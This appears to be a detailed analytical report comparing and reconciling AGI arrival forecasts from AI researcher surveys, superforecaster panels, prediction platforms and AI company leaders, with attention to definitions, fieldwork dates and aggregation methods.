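# Comparing and combining AGI forecasts from platforms, surveys and insiders

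## Who forecasts AGI, and what dates do they give now?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most or all intellectual work as well as people can. Researchers, company heads and amateur forecasters have published many dates for its arrival, some of them decades apart. The Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026) reports 2042 as the middle estimate in the newest large survey of AI researchers. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The forecasts differ partly because the two groups disagree about how fast AI is improving, but also because they answered almost two years apart and about different events.

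### Four kinds of source

The best-known survey of researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts recruits people by publication record, without requiring them to show forecasting skill. For the latest round, Portfolio reports, it emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at six leading venues, including NeurIPS and ICML. It got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability for a milestone, and analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and merge the curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

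The choice of respondents can bias these surveys in opposite directions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can do. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few people from the companies building the most advanced systems, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which it draws names.

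From 1 to 9 October 2026, the publication Cybernews ran a smaller online survey of 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* from the Romanian technology site Playtech.

Expert and superforecaster panels are the second kind of source. Superforecasters are people selected for their measured accuracy on past forecasting questions, mostly short-range and political ones. The Forecasting Research Institute put AI questions to superforecasters and subject experts in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), and has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of the general public, superforecasters and experts, including computer scientists, economists and technologists. LEAP's advantage over ESPAI is that it surveys the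 same people repeatedly. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters had answered both the first and eighth waves, so the institute could measure how far individuals had changed their forecasts.

Forecasters on platforms are self-selected. Anyone can open an account on Metaculus and forecast on a question with written resolution criteria, and the site combines the forecasts into one "community prediction". About 1,900 people have forecast on its question about the "first general AI system" and about 1,800 on its question about a "weakly general" one. Manifold is a market where users bet play money. Unlike most AI researchers, platform users have usually had feedback on their forecasts for shorter-term questions. But they are not a neutral sample. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of expert forecasts, judges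 that Metaculus draws people who are unusually interested in AI.

Insiders are the leaders and employees of companies building frontier AI who speak publicly about its timing. The most quoted are Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. No organisation samples this group or asks all of them the same question. They choose what to predict and how to word it, so their predictions often lack a number. For example, TechCrunch reported in October 2025 that Altman said OpenAI would have a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, and OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration* gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. That target is a company goal for one occupation, with no probability attached. Whether reaching it would amount to AGI depends on what one thinks happens after research is automated.

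Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as seeing a "reasonable chance" of a mass-casualty disaster or an overthrown government within six months. He clearly expects very capable AI soon, but his six-month window is for a catastrophe, not AGI, and "reasonable chance" could mean 10% or 40%.

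Lifland and colleagues don't fit neatly into any of these four groups. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*, builds quantitative models of AI progress, and publishes each author's own forecast. Eli Lifland also helps lead Samotsvety, a group of superforecasters that has engaged closely with AI. The team's dates are close to the insiders', but its forecasts include definitions and probabilities, which insiders' remarks mostly lack.

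### What a forecast date means

A date alone gives little information about a forecast. It should come from an *arrival distribution*, which gives the forecaster's probability, for each year, that AGI will have arrived by then. This probability can only rise over time. The year in which it reaches 50% is the *median date*, which newspapers usually report. A *quantile* is the same kind of date for any chosen probability, so the 25% date is the year in which the probability reaches 25%.

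Take two invented forecasters, Ada and Ben.

| Chance that AGI has arrived by the end of | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | 2050 | 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 3% | 20% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| Ben | 25% | 38% | 50% | 62% | 75% |

Ada and Ben both give 2040 as their median date for AGI. Ada is fairly sure that it will come in the late 2030s or the 2040s, and she gives a 25% chance that it will come by about 2036. Ben is much less certain, with a 25% chance that it will come by 2030 and a 25% chance that it will come after 2070. He therefore thinks AGI by 2030 is about eight times as likely as Ada does. That difference matters to someone deciding what to have ready by 2030, but their medians don't show it.

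In the 2023 round of ESPAI, as 80,000 Hours summarises it, researchers gave a 25% chance of AGI by the early 2030s and 50% by 2047. LEAP's experts in 2026 gave 25% by 2039 and 50% by 2050. The medians are three years apart, but the 25% dates differ by about seven.

Most arrival distributions are also skewed toward later dates, because AGI cannot come much sooner than now but could come very late. In the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system, the cumulative probability rises from 25% to 50% in about two and a half years, then takes nearly six more to reach 75%. This long tail puts the average date well past the median, so the two are not comparable. In April 2026, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a thinly traded copy of the Metaculus question, showed an "expected" date of 2036, which is an average. Part of the gap between that date and a Metaculus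 median would come from comparing two different statistics.

*Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Testing this takes many questions whose outcomes are known. AGI can arrive only once, so nobody can be shown to be well calibrated on AGI itself, and any reputation for calibration comes from other questions.

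Members of each group also disagree with one another, and the group's median doesn't show how much, just as one person's median doesn't show how uncertain they are. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a LEAP question on whether AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter only 30%.

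### The newest figures

The fieldwork date, when people gave their forecasts, matters as much as the forecasts themselves. AI Impacts published the 2024 round of ESPAI in September 2026, but the researchers it surveyed had answered in December 2024.

| Source | Fieldwork date | Definition in a few words | 25% date | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2024, from Portfolio | December 2024 | High-level machine intelligence (HLMI): machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Early 2030s in the 2023 round | 2042 |
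| LEAP Wave 8 experts, from the Forecasting Research Institute | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at limited cost | 2039, if before 2100 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP Wave 8 superforecasters | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | The same | – | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | 26 October 2026 | One system passes four tests, including robotics | March 2028 | November 2030 |
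| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | 26 October 2026 | One system passes an easier set of tests | September 2026 | September 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, from Lifland and colleagues | Published 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human ones | – | 2027, if no deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | Published 10 November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | Before 2028 for every author | 2027 or later, depending on the author |
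| AI company leaders as a group, from 80,000 Hours | January 2025 | Unclear | 2026 | "2–5 years" away |
| OpenAI's target | September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | – | March 2028, a goal and not a median |

The LEAP dates are conditional. The institute first asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and then asked for the year, assuming that this happens. The median expert gave a probability of 80%, and the experts' median year was 2050, so the unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (50% ÷ 0.8), which is about halfway between 2050 and the experts' 75% date of 2065. This gives an unconditional median of about 2057, though the estimate is rough because it multiplies the medians of two separate questions. Comparing LEAP's 2050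 with ESPAI's 2042 therefore understates the gap between the two surveys.

The AI Futures forecasts are also conditional, but on the opposite assumption, that neither companies nor governments deliberately slow AI down by much. Any chance of a slowdown would push the unconditional dates later. The forecasts are also very recent. In the team's previous forecasts, from August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. A report of 5 November from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, influenced the new forecasts most. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. Even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures model had given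 less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of the size the team inferred from this report.

This relies heavily on one document. Mother Jones notes that METR's four researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, which then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Lifland and colleagues say they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt these undermine the main conclusion. The blogger Zvi, a sympathetic reader, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He thinks some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility.

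The oddest entry is the 25% date for weakly general AI, 23 September 2026, which is a month before the forecast was made. Taken at face value, this means the Metaculus crowd gives more than a one-in-four chance that a qualifying system already exists and the question has not resolved yet. The forecast is therefore partly a prediction of how someone will read the resolution criteria.

80,000 Hours inferred the company leaders' 25% date of 2026 from what the leaders were saying in January 2025. Their phrase "2–5 years" is loose, and nobody asked them for quantiles.

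### The usual order, and where it breaks down

Surveys of researchers usually give the latest dates and insiders the earliest, while platforms fall in between. Forecasts from about the same time show this. In December 2024, ESPAI's researchers gave 2042. In February 2025, the median in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. That winter, company leaders were talking as if AGI might be two years away. The pattern looks similar in spring and summer 2026, when LEAP's experts gave 2050 and Metaculus' forecast in July was October 2032.

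The order of these dates and the gaps between them depend on the question as well as on who is answering. Portfolio reports that the researchers' median was 2042 when AI Impacts asked about the automation of every task, but 2098 when it asked about every occupation. That 56-year difference within one survey is larger than the gap between the researchers' HLMI date and any insider's.

The Cybernews survey does not fit the order. Of its 103 researchers, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. The median respondent therefore falls in the three-to-five-year group, or roughly 2029 to 2031, which is about the same as Metaculus's forecast. The sample is very small, and the definition of AGI is undemanding, a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The percentages are also shares of respondents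 who picked each answer, not probabilities that each person assigned. Still, surveys appear to give late dates partly because ESPAI and LEAP do.

Within LEAP, superforecasters now give an earlier date for AGI than experts, 2047 against 2050. The gap is small for dates so far away, but the superforecasters' position has changed. According to 80,000 Hours, superforecasters in the XPT gave AGI only a 25% chance by 2048, though they used the Metaculus definition and made their forecasts before ChatGPT. LEAP's superforecasters now give about 40% by 2047, after the same correction for the condition. They also give earlier dates than the experts on nearer-term questions. For AI completing software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, with 80% success, the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert 2030.

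Experts, however, still expect AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than superforecasters do. LEAP also asks both groups to rate that impact on a ten-level scale, where electricity is an 8. Among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice the experts' rise, but the experts' average was still higher, at 8.06.

The sources also don't always move in the same direction. ESPAI's median for HLMI has moved earlier in each round, from 2061 in 2016 to 2059, 2047 and then 2042. Metaculus' median for the first general AI system moved later during 2025, from April 2030 in February to July 2032 in August and June 2033 by late October. The October figure comes from a copy of the page for the companion question by Anthony (2020). The median for the weakly general question also moved later, but by less, from December 2026 in a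 December 2024 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* to May 2027 in July 2025.

Some of this drift occurs because each month that passes without AGI shifts the probability assigned to that month to later dates. Suppose the February 2025 forecast spread its first 25% evenly up to October 2026. Then about 7.5% had lapsed by August, and reallocating it would move the median by at most about 14 months. The median actually moved 27 months, so forecasters also changed their minds.

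ESPAI had no 2025 round, and its latest answers date from before the Metaculus median began moving later, so the two can't show that researchers came to expect AGI sooner during 2025 while forecasters on the platforms came to expect it later. The closest available comparison is LEAP's question about AI's impact, on which experts' expectations rose between summer 2025 and spring 2026, while the Metaculus median stayed at 2032 or 2033. Between July and 26 October 2026, the Metaculus median for the first general AI system moved almost two years earlier, to November 2030, and the median for the first weakly general system moved about a year earlier. Both readings predate the METR report.

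## What have published reviews and dashboards found by setting the sources side by side?

Published reviews and dashboards broadly agree that expected AGI dates have moved much earlier since 2020 and that AGI by 2030 is possible. But nobody has compared all the sources at the same date, using the same definition and statistic. When one tries to match them this way, some of the published gaps change by about a decade.

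### Comparing 25% dates

Benjamin Todd's review for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, first appeared in March 2025 and has been updated since. He compares five groups' estimates of the year by which AGI has a 25% chance of arriving.

| Group | When they forecast | 25% date |
|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders | January 2025 | 2026 |
| Metaculus forecasters | January 2025 | 2027 |
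| Samotsvety superforecasters | 2023 | About 2029 |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | About 2032 |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | 2047 |

Todd lists strengths and weaknesses for each group. Company leaders see the next generation of systems first and have been the most accurate about recent progress, but they have reasons to hype their work and have been too optimistic in the past. Researchers understand the technology, but they have no special skill at forecasting, and some of their answers have already proved wrong. The three forecasting groups have good records on near-term events, but that success may not carry over to AGI. The groups with the three earliest dates are also the ones Todd thinks are selected for being bullish on AI or interested in it.

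He puts "some weight on all the groups" without assigning numerical weights, and concludes that experts see AGI before 2030 as a realistic possibility, though many expect it to take much longer. That is a reasonable summary, but it isn't an average in the usual sense. The unweighted mean of his five dates is 2032. Leaving out the XPT superforecasters, about 33 people who made their forecasts before ChatGPT, moves the mean almost four years earlier, to 2028 or 2029.

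Comparing only the 25% dates also understates how far apart the groups are. In the review's text, Metaculus forecasters give AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, as of February 2026. For researchers the dates are about 2032 and 2047, so the groups are about three years apart at 25% and fourteen at 50%. The 25% date is a sensible choice for someone asking whether to prepare for AGI soon, but it leaves out most of the disagreement, which is about how long AGI might take if it doesn't come soon.

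Todd's table still gives the January 2025 figure for Metaculus, 2027, although his text gives the later figure and notes that both Metaculus dates moved back by two years in the preceding year. The later figure would put Metaculus level with Samotsvety. Both figures are now out of date.

A larger problem is that the rows in Todd's table run from 2022 to 2025, and opinion changed a lot in between. Metaculus' median for the first general AI system was 2040 in October 2022, when the XPT closed, and April 2030 in February 2025. So a good part of the table's 20-year gap between Metaculus and the XPT superforecasters could come from comparing a 2025 forecast with a 2022 one. Todd labels each row with its year and says researchers would probably give earlier answers now, but he doesn't estimate how much earlier.

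### Using definitions to put a limit on the gap

Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023), written with the Forecasting Research Institute, provides a better test of that gap because it removes the difference in dates. It compares the XPT forecasts with the Metaculus forecasts from 31 October 2022, the day XPT participants stopped updating theirs.

The definitions still differed, but Hadshar could rank them. The XPT asked when a single AI system would do all of the following:

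- pass a two-hour "adversarial" Turing test, in which judges actively try to tell the system from a human;
- answer questions well across many fields;
- solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play.

The superforecasters' milestone is harder than Metaculus' test for weakly general AI, which had a median of 2028, and easier than its test for the first general AI system, which had a median of 2040. If the superforecasters had agreed with the Metaculus crowd, their median should have fallen between those years. It was 2060, so at least 20 years of the gap was real disagreement, which neither the definitions nor the dates can explain.

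Hadshar's descriptions also show a mistake in the 80,000 Hours review. Todd labels the XPT and Samotsvety forecasts as using the same definition as Metaculus, including robotics. But the XPT question had no robotics test, and Samotsvety instead forecast when an AI could pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human with access to experts. The XPT superforecasters gave a much later date than Metaculus for an easier target, so the gap between them would be wider if both had forecast the same target.

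The 25% dates for XPT and Samotsvety are also indirect. XPT participants gave the years for probabilities of 5%, 50% and 95%, and the superforecasters' medians were 2035, 2060 and 2120. A straight line between the first two reaches 25% in 2046, so Todd probably interpolated in some way to get 2047. He inferred Samotsvety's 2029 from a probability of about 28% by 2030.

Hadshar's other comparisons are looser. The Samotsvety forecasts, made in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, put the probability of AGI at 31% by 2030 and 63% by 2050. The researcher surveys came out between 2017 and 2019, and their median forecasts for when machines would outperform people at every task ranged from 2060 to 2068.

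Hadshar also put some of the superforecasters' answers into the researcher Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model. It estimates when developers will be able to afford enough computing power to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution. With those inputs, the median was about 2080, compared with 2040 in Cotra's most recent forecast. The superforecasters were also more conservative than the researchers in those surveys, if machines that beat people at every task are a higher bar than transformative AI.

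I would not lean on the 2080 figure, and Hadshar doesn't present it as the superforecasters' own view.

The calculation kept Cotra's assumption about how much computing power transformative AI needs, one of the most disputed parts of the model. 80,000 Hours also notes that the superforecasters' predictions about growth in training compute have already proved wrong.

Even within the XPT, the date depended heavily on the question. In a follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023, the median superforecaster gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, this time defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or has a comparably profound effect. The superforecasters who answered the follow-up had also given 2060 as their median in the tournament, so a change of respondents doesn't explain the difference. Some answers were inconsistent. The median superforecaster gave a 3.8%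 chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only 3% that it would do so before 2100, although the longer period contains the shorter one. The follow-up didn't reward accuracy, which may have made people careless. Still, a reviewer who quotes a single XPT date as "the superforecasters' view" leaves out their answers to other versions of the question, which imply different dates.

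### Have independent methods moved the same way?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from the policy research organisation RAND, covers more methods: researcher surveys, forecasting platforms, models based on computing power, extrapolated trends and technology companies' investment levels. It mostly compares medians and examines which way they have moved.

One published comparison finds that forecasts have moved earlier under every method, and argues that agreement across "independent methods" strengthens the evidence. For surveys of researchers, it cites the earlier median in ESPAI's 2023 round. Metaculus' median moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Cotra's model gave about 2050 in 2020, and other analysts who put newer trends into such models get central estimates around 2030.

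Forecasts have clearly moved since 2020, but the methods aren't very independent. Researchers, platform users and modellers all changed their forecasts after seeing the same AI systems come out, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same conclusion from different information. These groups also read one another's forecasts. Hadshar lists "opinions of others" among the arguments that XPT teams gave for both shorter and longer timelines, and some participants discussed Metaculus' record on AI.

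RAND's authors accept part of this objection. They warn that the companies making the largest investments often make the most aggressive forecasts, so the spending and the forecasts reinforce each other. They advise decision-makers against treating each forecast as an independent data point to average. They would rather group experts by how they think AI will progress: those who expect scaling to be enough, those who think AGI needs new ideas, and those who doubt that AGI would transform the economy quickly. This advice is hard to reconcile with counting the methods' agreement as independent support.

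One of their supporting citations, which they call an "independent European policy assessment", has the same problem. It concluded that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040 or earlier, but RAND published it too, and they say it reviewed the same evidence. They also cite Todd's review for trends on other prediction markets, so agreement between their review and Todd's is weaker evidence than it seems.

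Comparing 2020 with 2026 also hides the direction of the most recent change. RAND wrote its drafts between October and December 2025, after Metaculus' median had spent most of the year moving later. RAND mentions that individual forecasters occasionally push their dates back, but Metaculus' median, one of the main sources for RAND's finding, reflects hundreds of people.

Language models wrote most of the report's text. The co-authors say they gave outlines to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5, then checked and revised the drafts. They caught invented citations, outdated facts and passages that conflated distinct concepts, and each co-author checked every reference.

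The report still contains at least one confusion. In discussing the 2023 researcher survey, ESPAI, it defines HLMI as AI that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical person, which is the definition from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. ESPAI's HLMI covers *every* task, a much higher bar, and the report's own summary gets this roughly right. Human authors make this kind of mistake too, so it doesn't show that the models were at fault. The report's authors saw no sign that errors in the drafts pushed the analysis in one direction, though they allow that the models may share blind spots. They chose their sources from their knowledge of the field and don't claim to have done a systematic review.

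### Merging different questions

Goodheart Labs' AGI Timelines Dashboard combines questions from Metaculus, Manifold and the real-money market Kalshi into one forecast. On 23 May 2026, its forecast for AGI was 2031, with an 80% interval from 2027 to 2043, according to *Timeline* (2026), a list of AGI predictions on a personal website. Because people can update their platform forecasts at any time, the dashboard largely avoids the problem of comparing forecasts made in different years, such as 2022 and 2025.

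It does so by mixing questions about different events. Manifold's *AGI When?* resolves to the year an AI can pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test. Metaculus' question about the first general AI system requires a system to pass a test of this kind plus three others, one of them in robotics. Unless the judges apply very different standards, the Metaculus event can't happen before the Manifold one.

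Suppose forecasters give a 65% chance that AI will pass the Turing test by the end of 2031, and a 35% chance that it will pass all four tests by then. The average is 50%, so a merged forecast would have a median of 2031, even though the forecasters' median is before 2031 for the Turing test and after 2031 for all four tests.

The interval is hard to interpret for the same reason. Some of the 16 years between 2027 and 2043 reflect uncertainty about when AI will pass a given test, and some reflect differences in difficulty between the tests. Changes over time are ambiguous too. In 2025 Metaculus' median for the first general AI system moved later by much more than its median for weakly general AI. A single line would have shown a moderate delay without showing that it mostly concerned the harder test. When one of the questions resolves, the operators must also decide whether to remove it. If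 they do, the combined forecast could jump to a later date on the day that AI passes a test.

In early 2025 a blogger collected AGI questions from several platforms and kept them separate, which makes these differences easier to see. Manifold users gave a 47% chance of AGI before 2028, while Metaculus' median was around the middle of 2030. The blogger thought Metaculus' robotics test might explain the difference. Prices on Kalshi and Polymarket, both real-money markets, implied a 24% and 27% chance that OpenAI would *announce* AGI during 2025. Manifold users gave only a 14% chance that AGI would arrive that year. Taken at face value, an announcement was almost twice as likely as AGI itself, so averaging those numbers would make little sense. The compilation doesn't correct for who uses each platform, and it covers only one moment.

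Collecting more predictions doesn't solve this problem. ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) cites the firm AIMultiple's analysis of 9,800 predictions. The result of such a count depends on which predictions the collector happened to find. If each survey respondent counts as one prediction, the 2023 and 2024 rounds of ESPAI would supply about 3,300, or a third of the total, and a company leader would supply one. Old predictions would count as much as new ones, even where the same person has since changed their mind. Most remarks also give a single date and no probability, so it isn't clear what one would be averaging.

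Lists can also give old forecasts new dates when they copy them from other lists. ABC Money attributes a January 2026 forecast to Samotsvety that gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2041. This looks very much like the group's January 2023 forecast. Hadshar's figures for that forecast are 31% by 2030 and 63% by 2050, and a straight line between them reaches 50% in about 2042.

Pooling forecasts properly requires turning each one into a probability distribution and then choosing a rule for combining them, as Atkinson did with the forecasts in a literature review by the research group Epoch AI. Even then, the combined forecast means little if the original forecasts are about different events.

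### Which adjustments each comparison made

Hadshar comes closest to a like-for-like comparison, but only between the XPT and Metaculus. None of the others converts its forecasts to a common definition.

| Comparison | Number compared | Different forecast dates | Different definitions | Selection of forecasters | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 25% date | Labelled, not adjusted | Labelled, two of them wrongly | Biases listed, not adjusted | Informal, in words |
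| RAND | Mostly medians, and their movement | Not adjusted | Discussed, not adjusted | Discussed, not adjusted | None |
| AGI Timelines Dashboard | Combined date and 80% interval | Mostly avoided by using live forecasts | Merged | Not adjusted | One forecast |
| Hadshar | Medians, and probabilities by fixed years | Matched for Metaculus only | Ranked, which puts a limit on the gap | Same respondents compared across the XPT and its follow-up | None |
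| Market questions, early 2025 | Medians and probabilities by year | Avoided by collecting them together | Discussed, not adjusted | Not adjusted | None |

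## Do these forecasts describe the same event, and can the differences be adjusted for?

These forecasts mostly don't describe the same event. Their definitions differ on whether AI must do physical work, how much it may cost and who decides that AGI has arrived. Some forecasts also assume that nothing slows AI down. These differences can be adjusted for, but only roughly, because in one survey two questions that look almost the same produced dates more than 50 years apart, and nobody has established why.

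### What each definition requires

| Milestone | What AI must be able to do | Robotics or physical work? | Cost limit? | Deployment? | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (ESPAI) | Every task, better than human workers | Yes, by implication | Cheaper than people | No | None |
| FAOL (ESPAI) | Every occupation, better than human workers | Yes, by implication | Cheaper than people | No | None |
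| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Pass a Turing test, a common-sense reading test and a school mathematics exam, and learn one Atari game | No | No | Public announcement only | Metaculus |
| First general AI (Metaculus) | Pass a harder Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems and assemble a model car | Yes | No | Public announcement only | Metaculus |
| AGI (LEAP) | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | At most five times the cost of human labour | On sale | More than half of the panel |
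| AGI (OpenAI's charter) | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Unclear | No | No | None |
| "Powerful AI" (Amodei) | Outdo Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields | No | No | No | None |
| Automated Coder (AI Futures Project) | Replace an AI company's entire coding staff | No | 5% of the company's computing power | No | None |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (AI Futures Project) | Make the company's human researchers obsolete | No | 1% for research, 5% for coding | No | None |
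| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI (AI Futures Project) | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No | Half of US AI computing power must cover any 10% of remote jobs | No | None |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the ESPAI wording, which says HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey asks respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether machines *could* do the work, not whether they are used for it. The FAOL question has the same instructions but asks about occupations instead of tasks.

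Metaculus lists specific tests instead of using broad terms like "every task." The robotics test in its harder question is to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions. A system that could replace every office worker but couldn't assemble the car would not meet that question's criteria.

LEAP's definition, from the Forecasting Research Institute, is the most detailed. It compares AI with how well professionals performed in 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation. A footnote in the post that gives this definition instead refers to "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Panelists probably answered the fuller wording, but anyone who quotes the footnote is describing a higher standard of performance.

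LEAP's experts are also forecasting what other panelists will say. On another question, about a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030, the institute first reported the answer as an ordinary probability. After criticism, partly from the blogger titotal, it changed the wording to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists *will say* this scenario fits best. A comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, records the correction. The AGI question uses a majority of panelists as its threshold, but a majority could still take years to recognise AGI, or declare it too early.

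OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that this definition doesn't specify which tasks count or what "most" means. If slightly more than half of all work by value is enough, AGI could come long before HLMI.

Dario Amodei avoids the term AGI in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and describes "powerful AI" instead. It has no body, but it can direct robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and it works alone on tasks that take people days or weeks. He doesn't specify a price, but he assumes enough computing power to run millions of copies, each working much faster than a person.

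The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also drops the term AGI in favour of narrower milestones. One of them, TED-AI, is an AI that could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The project has changed what some of its milestone names mean. In its earlier work, a superhuman AI researcher had to match a company's best researchers if they were 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous. Since December 2025, it only has to match the best researchers' productivity. The project's dates for this milestone from before and after the change therefore refer to different levels of ability.

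### Capability, deployment and transformation

RAND's report sorts forecasts into three stages. *Capability* begins when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. *Deployment* begins when companies build the ability into widely used products or workflows. *Societal transformation* begins when AI measurably affects things like productivity, jobs or national security on a large scale.

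The stages can be far apart. In US manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. AI could spread much faster, since companies can distribute software almost instantly, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Still, RAND notes that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

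This explains less about the dates than one might expect, because every milestone in the table is about capability or very close to it. Metaculus requires a public announcement and LEAP requires a product on sale, but neither requires that many people use the AI. The forecasts of transformation come from Cotra's model of transformative AI and LEAP's ten-level impact scale, which are not in the table. The milestones in the table differ mostly in how much AI must be able to do, and at what price.

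RAND's summary also puts one milestone in the wrong stage. It describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but ESPAI respondents are told to think about "feasibility, not adoption". A deployment requirement could explain why FAOL is forecast to come decades after HLMI, but FAOL has no such requirement, so the gap needs another explanation.

### Two wordings in one survey

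The HLMI and FAOL questions are the best evidence that wording matters. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains in *FAQ* that respondents are randomly assigned a version of a question. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 the FAOL question, so differences between the two groups are very unlikely to explain a gap of this size. Skipped questions can't explain much of it either, because at least 90% of the people who saw each ordinary question answered it.

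| Round | HLMI median | FAOL median | Gap | Years from survey to HLMI | Years from survey to FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 38 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 24 | 93 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 18 | 74 |

AI Impacts first published the 2022 HLMI date as 2059, and small changes to its code and data cleaning later moved the date by a year. The 2024 dates come from Portfolio.

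In all three rounds, respondents put FAOL about four times as far away as HLMI. The gap has almost halved since 2022 because both waits have shrunk in about the same proportion, so whatever makes respondents answer the two questions differently doesn't seem to have weakened.

The forecasts also place FAOL half a century after HLMI, which is strange. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too, because occupations consist of tasks. FAOL should then come no later than HLMI, or at most shortly afterwards. Grace and colleagues concede that the relation between tasks and occupations is debatable, but this seems very unlikely to explain such a large gap.

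They offer several possible explanations and have tested none of them directly.

One possible explanation is that only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption", so people answering the FAOL question might be allowing for wars or other disasters. The published numbers make this unlikely to be the main cause. In 2023, researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, which implies about 30% by 2037 if the probability rises linearly. They gave FAOL only 10% by 2037. For disruption alone to explain that difference, respondents would have to expect at least a two-in-three chance that a disaster stops AI within 14 years.

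Another possible explanation is that respondents think of physical labour when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". There is some evidence against this too. Before answering the FAOL question, respondents named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by life, physical and social science with 77. Healthcare practitioners, many of whom work with their hands, came third with 56. Respondents seem to have been thinking at least as much about difficult intellectual work as about manual work.

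The questions that come before the FAOL question could affect the answers. The FAOL group first considers truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then the occupation they expect to be automated last. Thinking about hard cases may make full automation seem further away. AI Impacts could test this by giving some respondents the FAOL question without the earlier ones.

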